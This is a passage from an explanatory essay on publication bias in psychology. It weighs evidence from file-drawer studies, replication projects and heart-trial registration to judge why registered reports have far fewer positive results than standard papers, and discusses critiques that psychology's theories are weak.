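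Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most of the loss happened before any editor was involved. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to publication. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had dropped a null result, 15 said they saw no chance of publishing it, and nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. This fits the case for in-principle acceptance rather well, because an editor's promise to publish removes the most common reason they gave for dropping null results.

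But a threefold difference on its own would raise the positive rate only from 44% to 70%. Reaching 96% would take a thirtyfold difference, or a threefold one with authors also turning about four-fifths of their negative studies into positive ones.

In this collection, 41% of the studies had strong results, 37% mixed and 22% null before selection. Among the published studies, the proportions were about 52%, 39% and 9%. Selection therefore raised the positive rate from 41% to about 52% if only strong results count as positive, or from 78% to about 91% if mixed results count too. Both increases are far smaller than 52 points.

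The TESS studies are all survey experiments, and they come from across the social sciences, not just psychology. Franco and her colleagues argue that publication bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere, since researchers who have won a competitive grant should be unusually keen to publish. This is plausible, because a psychologist who has spent two afternoons testing undergraduates loses much less by abandoning the study. The figures are also getting old. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), which follows later TESS projects, reports that researchers still leave insignificant results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade.

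A different method gives a much larger estimate of selection. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) used a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments from three leading journals. They reason that, without selection, original studies and replications should be interchangeable after adjusting for sample size, so a strong original with a weak replication should be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is much more common, weak originals must be missing, and the size of the imbalance shows how many.

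Andrews and Kasy applied this to 73 of the experiments with suitable statistics. They estimated that results significant at the 5% level were over a hundred times as likely to be published as results that missed the 10% level, and that results between the two levels were nearly five times as likely. Of the 73 original confidence intervals, 62 excluded zero, but only 28 did after correction for selection. The hundredfold figure is imprecise, and the estimated selection was weaker when they kept only replications whose protocols the original authors had approved.

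The threefold and hundredfold estimates can both be right, because the two teams measured different things. Franco and her colleagues counted whole studies. Andrews and Kasy's method picks up any selection between obtaining a result and publishing it, including when a researcher runs many analyses and writes up only the significant ones. If a study's main comparison failed but it was published because of another comparison, Franco's team would count the study as published, while Andrews and Kasy would count the main result as suppressed. Andrews and Kasy's figure therefore combines the file drawer with a good deal of what psychologists call p-hacking.

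### Half of published claims replicate

If the standard literature contains many false positives, other researchers should fail to reproduce them. In the largest recent test, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Other researchers reviewed the replication plans in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

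The replications produced a significant result in the original pattern for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied several claims, and when each paper counts equally, the rate is 49.3% overall and 49.0% for the 58 psychology papers. Across papers, the median correlation (r, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one) fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. This means that a factor that had appeared to account for about 6% of the variation between people accounted for about 1%.

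Comparing the replication rate with the table above gives the advocates some support. If authors hid negative studies but never converted them into positive ones, 94% of published positives would be real effects, and powerful replications should confirm nearly all of them. With half the negative studies converted, 61% would be real, and with four-fifths converted, 51%. The actual replication rate is roughly half, which is much closer to the scenarios with a lot of p-hacking and HARKing. It is also consistent with the threefold file drawer that Franco and her colleagues observed, which corresponds to the four-fifths scenario.

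Replications can fail for other reasons, so this agreement is not reliable evidence. A replication with 545 people, the median size in the project, would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25 but would miss a real correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. Some of the failures are therefore probably real effects that are much smaller than the original papers claimed. For 24 claims, the replication found a significant result with a pattern opposing the original. If false positives were the only problem, chance would produce about three of these, so some effects probably differ between settings or populations. Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication does not show the original claim to be wrong.

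A replication rate cannot measure the file drawer either, although people often use it that way. Vu (2022) explains in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* that the rate is the share of significant findings that replicate, so the number of unpublished insignificant findings does not affect it.

Vu gives an example in which many teams study a drug whose true effect is 2.5 times the standard error of their estimates. The average published estimate is 2.50 if journals publish everything, 2.99 if they publish only significant results, and 1.87 if they prefer insignificant results by five to one. But in all three cases, the average significant estimate is 2.99 and 77% of the significant findings replicate, even though the replicators aimed for 90%.

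The replicators miss their target because they base their sample sizes on the published estimates. Significant results are usually partly due to luck, so their estimates are too high and replications planned around them are too small. Vu modeled this process without any p-hacking and applied the model to the 2015 psychology project that Andrews and Kasy had used. The replicators had aimed for 92% of replications to succeed, but only 36% did. The model predicted 54%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The remaining third has to come from p-hacking, differences between settings and poor measurement.

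*A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* goes further and argues that the replication rate is a poor measure of a field's quality. Its analysis, which corrects for publication bias, finds that significant results often fail to replicate but very probably have the right direction. If so, many of the "false" positives in the table are real effects whose size was overestimated.

We can therefore learn quite a lot from the replications about the published positives, but very little about the missing negatives. The replications count against the idea that psychologists reach 96% positive results by testing large and obvious effects, because such effects would have replicated.

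### Heart trials before and after registration

Trials in medicine allow something closer to a before-and-after comparison. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute since 1970. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did.

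All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials in advance. Registration obliged them to name a primary outcome, such as deaths from heart disease, before publication. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later teams could have reported a positive result if they had been free to choose their outcome, and 12 of the 25 had found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. So nearly half might have claimed success under the old rules, which is not far from the earlier 57%.

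The file drawer can't explain this drop, because trials this expensive nearly always get published (97% of them, according to an earlier analysis by the institute). The heart trials therefore suggest that authors' freedom to pick their outcomes can by itself produce a difference of about 50 points. This strengthens the weakest part of the advocates' case, which is that authors would have to turn a large number of negative studies into positive ones.

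Every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some candidates. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment rather than a placebo (64% used placebos, compared with 60% earlier), and drug companies' involvement would have made positive results more likely. They also considered whether drug companies had run short of effective new heart drugs, because approvals had been falling since about 1998.

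The choice of outcome changed as well. By a rough sort of the listed trials, about half of the earlier ones measured things like blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change doesn't seem to account for the drop in positive results, even though it is easier to lower blood pressure than to prevent deaths. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, about 7 of 14 earlier ones were positive, compared with only 1 of 21 later ones.

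The heart trials mainly show what is possible in psychology. A psychologist who gives students a questionnaire has at least as many outcomes to choose from as a cardiologist, and less oversight. But the 50-point difference can't be applied directly to psychology. Hypotheses about heart drugs may be true more or less often than hypotheses about memory, and researchers who can quietly abandon a study may be less likely to search its outcomes for a positive result.

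### Why the size of the bias is still unknown

All the calculations of selection above assume that 44% of standard reports would be positive without bias, and the results depend heavily on that figure. If the unbiased rate were 70%, negative studies would need to be published about one-tenth as often as positive ones to produce 96% positive reports. If it were 90%, they would need to be published a little over one-third as often, and a file drawer the size of the one Franco and her colleagues found would be enough to produce the 96% without any p-hacking.

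Without bias, a 90% rate of positive findings is hard to believe, since it would require every hypothesis to be true and every study to have 90% power. It also fits badly with replications that fail half the time. But a rate of 60% or 70% is not absurd, and the replication project's results don't rule it out, because low power and exaggerated effects explain some of the failures.

The amount of selection needed to explain the gap also depends on which comparison we use. If we treat O'Mahony's averages of 46% and 78% as simple counts of hypotheses, a failed hypothesis would need to be about a quarter as likely to be published as a successful one, which is a moderate and believable bias.

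Estimates of how much bias inflates effects vary in the same way. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022), a survey of over 68,000 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies), puts the average bias in psychology at 0.13 standard deviations, which would be about two-thirds of a word pair in the walking experiment. The drop in the median psychology correlation in the 2026 replications, from 0.29 to 0.11, corresponds to nearly 0.4 standard deviations, or about two word pairs. Part of the difference arises because Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive claims, which are the most exaggerated. Even the smaller correction lowers the estimated probability that there is any effect in the typical psychology meta-analysis from 98.9% to 55.7%.

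Some bias is very hard to deny, because Franco and her colleagues found that null results often went unpublished, and honest studies of ordinary statistical power could not reach a 96% rate of positive results. To say how much of the 52-point gap this bias explains, we would need to know how often the hypotheses in standard reports would have been supported without it. Nobody knows that rate, and registered reports supply it only if they test the same sort of hypotheses as standard reports rather than riskier ones.

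## The view that different studies are submitted as registered reports

Authors choose the format, and they have good reason to use registered reports for the studies most likely to fail. Suppose the psychologist with the walking experiment has two ideas. She is fairly sure that walking after learning helps people remember. She also suspects that walking backwards helps even more, but gives that only a one in five chance of being true. The ordinary walking study will probably work and be easy to publish, so she has little reason to wait several months for a Stage 1 decision. The backwards study will probably find nothing, so she has much more to gain from a promise to publish it whatever the result. If she registers only the backwards study, her registered report will be less likely to confirm its hypothesis than her standard one, even if she is honest in both.

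People who favour the format accept that differences in the studies submitted could explain part of the gap. O'Mahony notes that authors may use registered reports for predictions they doubt, and that the format may appeal to unusually conscientious researchers. She concludes that her data can't show what causes the gap. The view that different studies are submitted has at least five versions, and each makes a different prediction.

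- Authors may submit riskier hypotheses because publication is safe. If so, experts who saw only the hypotheses and methods would expect fewer of the registered predictions to succeed.
- Sceptics may use the format to test claims they doubt. Registered reports should then fail mostly when the authors are testing somebody else's theory.
- Registered reports may include more replications, in which case the gap should shrink when these are left out.
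- More careful authors may prefer the format. Standard reports by the same people should then have relatively few positive results too.
- Journals that offer the format may be stricter about everything they publish, in which case their standard reports should also have relatively few positive results.

Riskier hypotheses, sceptical authors and replications would all lower π, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If they explain the gap, then 44% is too low an estimate of how often psychologists' ordinary hypotheses hold up. Careful authors and strict journals would instead produce fewer positive results because there is less p-hacking and fewer null results go unpublished. The standard literature would then be as biased as the format's advocates believe, but the format would not be removing the bias, so a journal that adopted it would not reform its existing authors.

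### Evidence on the five explanations

Replications are the easiest to check. They explain only about six of the 52 points.

That also limits how much the presence of sceptics can explain, because the obvious way to challenge a finding is to repeat the study. But a sceptic can also design a new experiment to challenge a theory, and a coder would count it as original research. Testing this explanation would require sorting registered reports by whether their authors had previously argued for or against the theory, which existing comparisons do not do. Sceptics can be biased too. A psychologist who wants a theory to fail could run a weak test of it, although Stage 1 reviewers can insist on a large sample and on checks that the experiment could detect an effect.

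Strict journals cannot explain the 32-point gap that O'Mahony found, because she took both kinds of article from the same journals. She also found no significant relationship in either format between the share of supported hypotheses and a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other researchers cite its articles.

No comparison in psychology has both matched the journals and left out the replications. O'Mahony recorded which of her papers contained replications, so somebody could make this comparison with her data.

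There is little evidence on whether more careful authors choose registered reports over standard ones. O'Mahony found few differences between the two groups in seniority, country or team size, but researchers who are alike in these ways can still differ in how careful they are. A more useful study would compare how often the same people report positive results in each format, but nobody seems to have done this.

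Whether registered reports test riskier hypotheses is the hardest question to assess, because it is hard to tell from a report how risky a hypothesis was. Very specific predictions are one risky kind, because they can be wrong in more ways. O'Mahony classified hypotheses by whether they applied to a whole article, to one study or to a particular result. In the average registered report, 89% were of the most specific kind, compared with 86% in the average standard report, so registered predictions were not noticeably more specific. But a prediction can be riskier without being more specific. "Walking backwards improves memory" is much more likely to be wrong than "walking improves memory". The comparison is also unfair to registered reports if some researchers wrote the hypotheses in their standard reports after seeing the results, because it is easy to be specific about known results.

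Registered hypotheses may also be more likely to be true than standard ones. Stage 1 reviewers can recommend rejecting an implausible hypothesis, and a psychologist who has to recruit and pay 260 people may prefer to test an idea she believes in.

The parapsychology comparison avoids the problem of risk. If nobody has psychic powers, every hypothesis in that journal was false, and authors could not have saved the riskier ones for registered reports. Yet tests in standard reports were still more than three times as likely to be significant. Both kinds of article appeared in the same journal, so differences in strictness between journals can't explain the gap, though differences in how careful the authors were still could. The result shows that a large gap can arise without any difference in the hypotheses, but not how much of the gap in ordinary psychology arose that way.

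### How the 52 points might divide

With the formula from the previous section, we can see how much the choice of hypotheses would explain under different assumptions. Assume, as before, that registered reports are unbiased and have 90% power, so that about 46% of their hypotheses are true. Now suppose that authors of standard reports pick safer hypotheses, of which 80% are true. With the same power and no bias, the share of positive results in standard reports would be

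0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

Selection, meaning that different hypotheses go into the two formats, would then account for 29 of the 52 points, the difference between 44% and 73%. Bias would account for the other 23, the difference between 73% and the actual 96%.

| True hypotheses in standard reports (π) | Positive results without bias | Points due to selection | Points due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
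| 40% | 39% | −5 | 57 |
| 46% | 44% | 0 | 52 |
| 60% | 56% | 12 | 40 |
| 80% | 73% | 29 | 23 |
| 100% | 90% | 46 | 6 |

Each increase of ten percentage points in π shifts 8.5 points of the gap from bias to selection, and the two contribute equally when π is about 76%. In the top row, registered hypotheses are more likely to be true than standard ones, so selection narrows the gap and bias has to account for more than the whole of it. In the bottom row, every hypothesis in standard reports is true, and bias still accounts for some of the gap.

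The assumption of 90% power favors the selection account, because many standard reports have smaller samples. If their power is only 50% and 80% of their hypotheses are true, an unbiased literature would have 41% positive results, which is less than the registered rate. Bias would then have to add 55 points to reach 96%. Selection would still add 29 points, but low power would subtract 32.

Selection could, however, explain all of O'Mahony's smaller gap. An unbiased literature with 90% power would reach the 78% positive results in her standard reports if about 86% of its hypotheses were true. But nearly all of those positive results would then be real, which would make it hard to explain why about half of psychology papers fail to replicate. An unbiased literature would also be inconsistent with the unpublished null results that Franco and her colleagues found. Selection may well explain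 a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Researchers' ratings of the two formats

Another possible reason for the low rate of positive results is that registered reports are worse studies. A badly run experiment can miss a real effect, and an author whose publication is guaranteed might become careless or settle for a dull question. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking 353 researchers to review published papers of both kinds. *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (Center for Open Science, 2021) reports that the study covered 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics and appeared in the same journals at about the same time.

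Each researcher reviewed one registered report and one matched paper, in random order. For each paper, they first read the introduction, preliminary evidence and methods of the last study, and rated it on 8 criteria, such as the novelty of the question and the rigour of the method. They then read the results and discussion and rated 7 more criteria, including the importance of the findings. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave 4 overall ratings. Because they rated the question and the method before reading the results, a disappointing finding could not influence those ratings.

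Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the method, the rigour of the analysis and the overall quality of the paper. They were slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, and standard papers could plausibly be a little better on these two. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a review for neuroscientists, summarizes the result as no difference in novelty or creativity and a large difference in rigour.

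This makes it hard to blame the low rate of positive results on bad experiments or boring questions. It also counts slightly against the idea that researchers use registered reports for hypotheses they think are unlikely to be confirmed, since reviewers would probably find such studies more novel. But a study can be unlikely to produce a positive result without being novel, as with a fifth attempt to show that a doubtful effect exists or a sceptic's test of a famous theory.

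The ratings don't show whether the format made the papers better. Reviewers at Stage 1 may have improved the designs, or better researchers may have chosen the format. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, but this only partly addresses the second possibility, because a researcher may save her best-planned project for a registered report and write up a quick one in the usual way. Tim Errington, who helped lead the study, acknowledged that nobody had randomly assigned the research to a format, and that the conclusion therefore depends on how well the comparison papers were chosen.

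The study also comes from an organization with a stake in the result. The Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, began it in 2017 with a grant from the James S. McDonnell Foundation. The Center planned a blind evaluation, but the blinding was partial, and an unusually detailed methods section could have revealed that a paper was a registered report.

### What would settle the question

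A fairly easy test would be to give experts the hypotheses and methods from both kinds of paper, without the results, and ask them to estimate the chance that each hypothesis would be supported. If they expected far more of the hypotheses in standard papers to be supported, selection would be a large part of the explanation.

HARKing would make the hypotheses in standard reports look more plausible to the experts than they had seemed before the results were known. It would be better to take the hypotheses from documents written before the study, such as grant proposals or applications to ethics committees.

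A randomized trial would be more convincing. The organizers would collect proposals for unstarted studies and choose half at random to go through Stage 1 review. The other researchers would run their studies and submit them to the same journals in the usual way. The two groups would then have about the same proportions of unlikely hypotheses, replications, sceptical researchers and careful researchers, so a difference in positive results would have to come from the format. If the true rates were 73% and 96%, as in the example above, about 50 published papers in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

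The trial's organizers would need to follow every study to the end, even if it was never published. They would also have to decide when to tell authors which group they are in. If authors find out after writing their proposals, the trial measures what the format does to a given study. If they find out before choosing a hypothesis, those in the registered group may pick a riskier one, and the trial measures this effect as well. Doing it both ways would separate the two effects. Even then, the trial might underestimate the usual amount of bias, because authors in the standard group would know that somebody had a dated copy of their original plan.

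Researchers have been trying to arrange something like this for several years. Clark, Drax and colleagues (2021) studied the feasibility of a randomized trial of funding partnerships, in which a funder and a journal combine the grant application and the Stage 1 review into one process. Funding partnerships seem a sensible place for such a trial, because funders routinely see proposals before there are any results.

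Nosek and colleagues (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a randomized trial of registered reports. The foundation awarded the Center for Open Science $750,000 for September 2022 to August 2026 to run the trial in collaboration with journals, according to HigherGov's copy of the award record, *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*. The Center has used the grant for two projects, but neither compares registered reports with standard reports.

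The Global Flourishing Study surveys about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers could see each year's data early if they submitted either a preregistration or a Stage 1 manuscript. In *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*, the Center for Open Science invites these researchers to be randomly assigned to one of the two. Because the comparison group also has to submit a plan, the trial can show what peer review and the possibility of in-principle acceptance add to preregistration, but it can't explain a gap between registered reports and papers that mostly had no registered plan.

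The experiment has other limitations as a test of bias. Participants learn their group before they submit a plan, so they can adjust their hypotheses to suit it. Those assigned to registered reports can abandon the format if it isn't working for them, which would make the groups more alike. The Center says it is mainly interested in researchers' experiences and in how long the process takes. The reward for taking part has also shrunk. According to Baylor University's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), since April 2026 anyone has been able to download the first two years of data without registering a plan.

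The other project tests a policy called Registered Revisions, which applies in-principle acceptance at a much later stage of research, when reviewers of an ordinary manuscript ask for new data or analyses. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* explains that the authors are then randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, they write a plan for the extra work, and if the editor approves it, the journal promises, before they do the work, to publish the paper. In the other, they revise the paper in the usual way.

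Suppose the psychologist has submitted a standard report showing that walkers remember more, and a reviewer asks her to repeat the experiment with older volunteers. Under Registered Revisions, she can report that walking didn't improve their memory without losing the publication. But she had already chosen her hypothesis, run the first experiment and decided it was worth submitting. Any p-hacking in that experiment has already happened, and if it had failed, she might never have sent it to a journal. The trial can detect bias in the extra work, but not the bias that produced the original result or kept other studies from being submitted.

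The main outcome in these trials is the time from submission to a final decision, although the Center is also recording how often authors report null results. The seven journals in the pilot had randomized 24 manuscripts by 31 May 2025, and 5 of these had reached a final decision. The Center considered this a successful test of the procedure and began recruiting more journals, but five decisions are far too few to draw any conclusions about bias.

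Neither project appears to have published results on bias by early October 2026, although the grant was due to end in August. *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research*, the Center for Open Science's annual report for 2025, does not mention either trial among the year's highlights.

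## The view that the rate of positive results is the wrong measure

Some psychologists think the rates of positive results, 44% and 96%, are the wrong thing to argue about. In their view, psychology's main problem is weak theory. Many of its hypotheses are so vague that almost any result could count as support, which means researchers learn little from testing them, even if they report the results honestly.

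The complaint is about as old as registered reports. In a 2013 post quoted in *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), the psychologist Denny Borsboom welcomed the work of the Center for Open Science but thought it reflected badly on psychology that so many people considered it necessary. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test tells us about a theory only if the statistical model matches the theory, and that registering the test does nothing to improve the match. They were writing about preregistration, but the same reasoning applies to a Stage 1 plan.

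### Why fixing a vague hypothesis adds little

The psychologist with the walking experiment has a theory that light exercise strengthens new memories. The theory doesn't specify how long the exercise must last, how soon after learning it must come, or how much it helps, so she chooses a ten-minute walk straight after learning and predicts a benefit of two word pairs. Her registered plan fixes these details, so her specific prediction can fail.

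The theory is much harder to discredit, because if the walkers do no better, a supporter can say that ten minutes was too short. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, describe how researchers can protect a theory like this by stretching it to cover results outside its original scope, or by narrowing it afterwards so that it seems to have predicted exactly what happened.

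A positive result doesn't support the theory much either. With 130 people in each group, a significant difference is 18 times as likely if walking adds two pairs as it is if walking does nothing (0.90 / 0.05), which is good evidence that walking helps. But a rival theory that any break from a screen improves memory would also predict that walkers will beat people who sat looking at their phones. The result is then equally likely under both theories and gives no reason to prefer either.

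Szollosi and colleagues made this point more sharply in an early draft. If someone predicts the outcome of an experiment at random and turns out to be right, nobody would trust her next prediction, even if she had registered the first one. Wagenmakers answered the draft sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*.

In very large studies, random predictions could succeed quite often. Suppose that everything people do after learning shifts their recall by half a word pair, up or down, and that a researcher predicts the direction by tossing a coin. With 130 people in each group, she would get a positive result about 6% of the time. With 3,700 in each group, she would get one nearly half the time, slightly more often than the 44% for registered reports now. Most registered reports are far too small for this to explain their rate, but the example shows that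 researchers can get a respectable rate of positive results without a good theory.

In *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, Haeffel (2022) makes this criticism and also argues that reporting is biased. He blames p-hacking, HARKing and similar practices for the near-universal confirmation of hypotheses. He also complains that psychologists rarely test theories in ways that could refute them, and cites a review of *Psychological Science* between 2009 and 2019, in which just 15% of the articles set out to test what a theory predicted. He argues that even if every finding replicated, psychologists would be collecting disconnected results.

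Haeffel's main example is a 2021 article in which more than 30 clinical psychologists warned that the pandemic would probably bring a substantial and sustained rise in mental illness. Writing in 2022, he cites a review of almost 1,000 studies which found that distress rose in the first months but that most measures were back to normal by mid-2020. He takes this as a sign that psychologists' accumulated findings do little to help them predict. But the warning was specific enough to be proved wrong, and he thinks theories should be too.

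Unlike Szollosi and his colleagues, Haeffel wants journals to make registered reports the default. He reads the 44% rate of positive results as evidence that psychologists don't mind being wrong as long as they get published. That inference is weaker if psychologists use registered reports to test ideas they never believed in.

### How vague the hypotheses in registered reports are

Stage 1 reviewers are supposed to check the hypotheses, so registered reports should state them more clearly than standard reports do. O'Mahony predicted this but found only limited support for it. She found no hypothesis in 30 of her 170 registered reports (18%) and 99 of her 340 standard reports (29%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. A missing hypothesis isn't always a fault, because some of these papers were openly exploratory. Among the papers with hypotheses, clarity did not differ between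 the formats, and she had to infer about a third of the hypotheses in each.

These figures measure whether a prediction was present, not whether it was precise. "Walking improves memory" and "walking adds at least two word pairs" would both count as clearly stated. HARKing may also have made the standard reports look better, as O'Mahony acknowledges. She compared a small number of published papers, 12 in each format, with their original plans and found signs of HARKing only in the standard reports.

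A 2022 study by Scheel, which O'Mahony summarizes, provides more direct evidence of vagueness. Many of the hypotheses she examined in registered reports were so unclear that she could not work out how the authors had tested them, and the wording often changed within an article. The authors reported their findings, but readers typically couldn't check whether those findings bore on the hypothesis. This also makes the 44% less reliable than it looks, because a coder who can't connect a hypothesis to a test has to take the authors' word for the outcome.

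Reviewers can demand precise predictions at Stage 1, but they don't reliably do so. Syed and Frankenhuis, who favour registered reports, say that how much the format sharpens predictions depends on the people involved.

### When a negative result is informative

In over half of registered reports, the first hypothesis is not supported, so the value of the format depends heavily on what we can learn from a negative result. A psychologist may find no benefit from walking, for example, because there is none, because her study was too small, or because something went wrong with the experiment.

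High power addresses the problem of a small sample, but ruling out a broken experiment takes a positive control, which checks that the method can detect a known effect. For example, the psychologist could show half of the word pairs once and the other half three times. Repetition is known to improve memory, so if her volunteers recall the repeated pairs no better, she knows that the memory test failed and that she can't learn anything about walking from it, even with 130 people in each group.

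A manipulation check is a related safeguard that tests whether the treatment did what the researcher intended, for instance whether the walkers' heart rates went up. O'Mahony found these checks much more often in registered reports than in standard papers, but only 119 of the 510 papers in her sample had any.

The psychologist also needs the equivalence test from her registered plan, to see whether she can rule out a benefit of two pairs. Suppose the walkers recall 20.3 pairs on average and the sitters 20.0. The difference is 0.3 pairs. With 130 people in each group and a standard deviation of five, the standard error of that difference, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is

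5 × √(2/130) ≈ 0.62

The ordinary test compares the difference with zero. It is 0.3 / 0.62 ≈ 0.48 standard errors away, which gives a p-value of about .63, so there is no significant benefit. The equivalence test compares the difference with two pairs:

(2 − 0.3) / 0.62 ≈ 2.7

If walking added two pairs, a difference of 0.3 or less would occur only about three times in a thousand (p ≈ .003), so she can conclude that any benefit is smaller than two pairs. A full equivalence test would also compare the difference with minus two pairs to rule out an equally large harm, and the data easily pass that comparison too.

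With 20 people in each group, she could conclude very little from the same averages. The standard error would be 1.58, so the difference would be only 1.1 standard errors below two pairs (p ≈ .15). If walking has no effect, the larger study has about a 94% chance of ruling out a benefit of two pairs, and the smaller study has about a 34% chance.

The psychologist chose the threshold of two pairs by judging what benefit would be worth having. Her theory doesn't predict how large the benefit should be, so the equivalence test cannot refute it. A supporter could still say that walking adds one pair. The test is a good way to decide whether students should bother to take a walk, but the same result could settle a theoretical question only if the theory were more precise.

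Large samples and a fixed plan don't protect against a bad statistical model either. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, simulated a relationship in which one quantity rises by 20 for every unit increase in another. When the analysis ignored measurement error, a sample of 100 gave a 95% confidence interval of about 7.9 to 12.4, far below the true value. Under some conditions, almost every repetition of such a study would reproduce the same false result. A good Stage 1 reviewer might spot the problem, but registration alone would only commit the researcher to the flawed analysis.

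### Whether better theory would make registration unnecessary

*Preregistration revolution* (Nosek, 2017) bases its case for preregistration on the difference between prediction and "postdiction", which means explaining results one has already seen. Hindsight makes the two easy to confuse, and researchers then treat an explanation of known results as if it had passed a test.

Szollosi and colleagues consider it irrelevant whether researchers choose an analysis before or after seeing the data. They argue that a strong theory determines which comparisons to make, so a researcher who follows it isn't picking among many analyses. They also argue that registration won't improve a weak theory.

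Wagenmakers agrees that registration cannot make up for weak theory, and that old data can support a new theory as long as they did not inspire it. But he objects to using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it, because the hypothesis is then almost bound to look good. He also challenges the critics to name one psychological theory that settles which comparisons to make and leaves no room for alternatives, and he doubts that they can. He notes that even astrophysicists commonly use blinded analyses, which keep the analyst from seeing the real results while choosing a method.

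The claim that theory could replace registration seems to be the weakest point in the critics' case. It could be true only in a field with very strong theories, and the critics themselves say that psychology has few. Lakens (2025) observes that other critics reject preregistration for the opposite reason.

The two most persistent critics, Donkin and Szollosi, make a better argument in *Unpacking the Disagreement*. They say that existing data can rigorously test an explanation researchers thought of after seeing a result, if the explanation implies something beyond that result. Suppose the psychologist sees that walking helped only her older volunteers, and suspects that it works by relieving afternoon tiredness. If she is right, older volunteers tested in the morning should have gained nothing. She already has the data to check this, and the check could prove her wrong.

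That is a real test only if she would have reported a failure. If she checks five such implications and writes up the one that holds, she is p-hacking again, and readers cannot tell. *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) proposes an alternative with the same problem. Rubin doubts that readers need to know what a researcher originally planned if they have what he calls contemporary transparency, which includes clear reasons for the hypotheses and analyses in the finished paper. Clear reasons help readers judge an argument, but a researcher can usually find them for whichever analysis worked.

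Devezer and colleagues also dispute the rule that researchers must never use data twice, and think reformers state such rules without saying when they hold. Wagenmakers replied in *The torture of straw men* that both main schools of statistics provide a basis for distinguishing data-dredging from foresight.

Each side is partly right, and the idea of a severe test helps to show how. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Freedom to p-hack makes a test less severe, and registration removes that freedom.

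Another way is to predict too little. Suppose the psychologist's theory is wrong, but walking still adds one word pair because it gets people away from their phones. If she predicts only that walkers will do better, she has about a 36% chance of a positive result with 130 people in each group. If her theory had implied a narrower prediction, an observed benefit of between two and four pairs, her chance would have been about 5%. If she is right and the true benefit is three pairs, the narrow prediction still succeeds 89% of the time. She would need a better theory to make such a prediction, though registration can then hold her to it.

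Lakens (2024) thinks researchers should be able to defend preregistration with a logical argument, whether or not anyone has measured its benefits. He was responding to a review that covered 104 conclusions about measures to make research more replicable. Of these, 60 were positive and only one was negative, but the evidence was often thin. Lakens cares about whether a scientist's methods, aims and theories fit together. On that view, researchers who want to test a claim severely have a good reason to preregister the test, but those with other aims may not.

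The complaint about weak theory still stands, and defenders of registered reports hardly dispute it. Syed and Frankenhuis call the vast majority of theories in their field "gravely underspecified". Even writers from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which uses behavioural research in government, concede in a reply to Szollosi and colleagues that applications of this research are only as good as the theories behind them. The fall in positive results from 96% to 44% may therefore reflect more honest reporting, but it does not show that psychologists are testing better ideas.

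The claim that registration is therefore redundant is weaker, especially for registered reports. These critics mostly write about preregistration, and a better theory would not help get negative results published. Donkin and Szollosi also object, correctly, that a researcher's preferences shape the question and the design before she registers anything, but in a registered report the reviewers see both while she can still change them.

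### Whether the format discourages exploration

If psychology's theories are weak, psychologists may need to explore more before they test anything, an argument O'Mahony attributes to a 2020 paper by Scheel and colleagues. Much of the groundwork for a good hypothesis is describing what people do, improving measurements and trying out models. A format built around testing hypotheses could draw effort away from this work.

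Researchers can add labelled exploratory analyses to a registered report, but that doesn't help someone whose whole study is exploratory. Syed and Frankenhuis accept that such work may not suit the format. They also say that many researchers who describe their work as exploratory turn out to have clear hypotheses, which those researchers call "expectations".

The editor who introduced registered reports at *Psychological Science*, originally for direct replications, also thinks they don't suit all research. In the Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research*, he gives the example of a study prompted by a fire or a flood. A psychologist who wants to know how people remember a flood can't wait several months for a Stage 1 decision.

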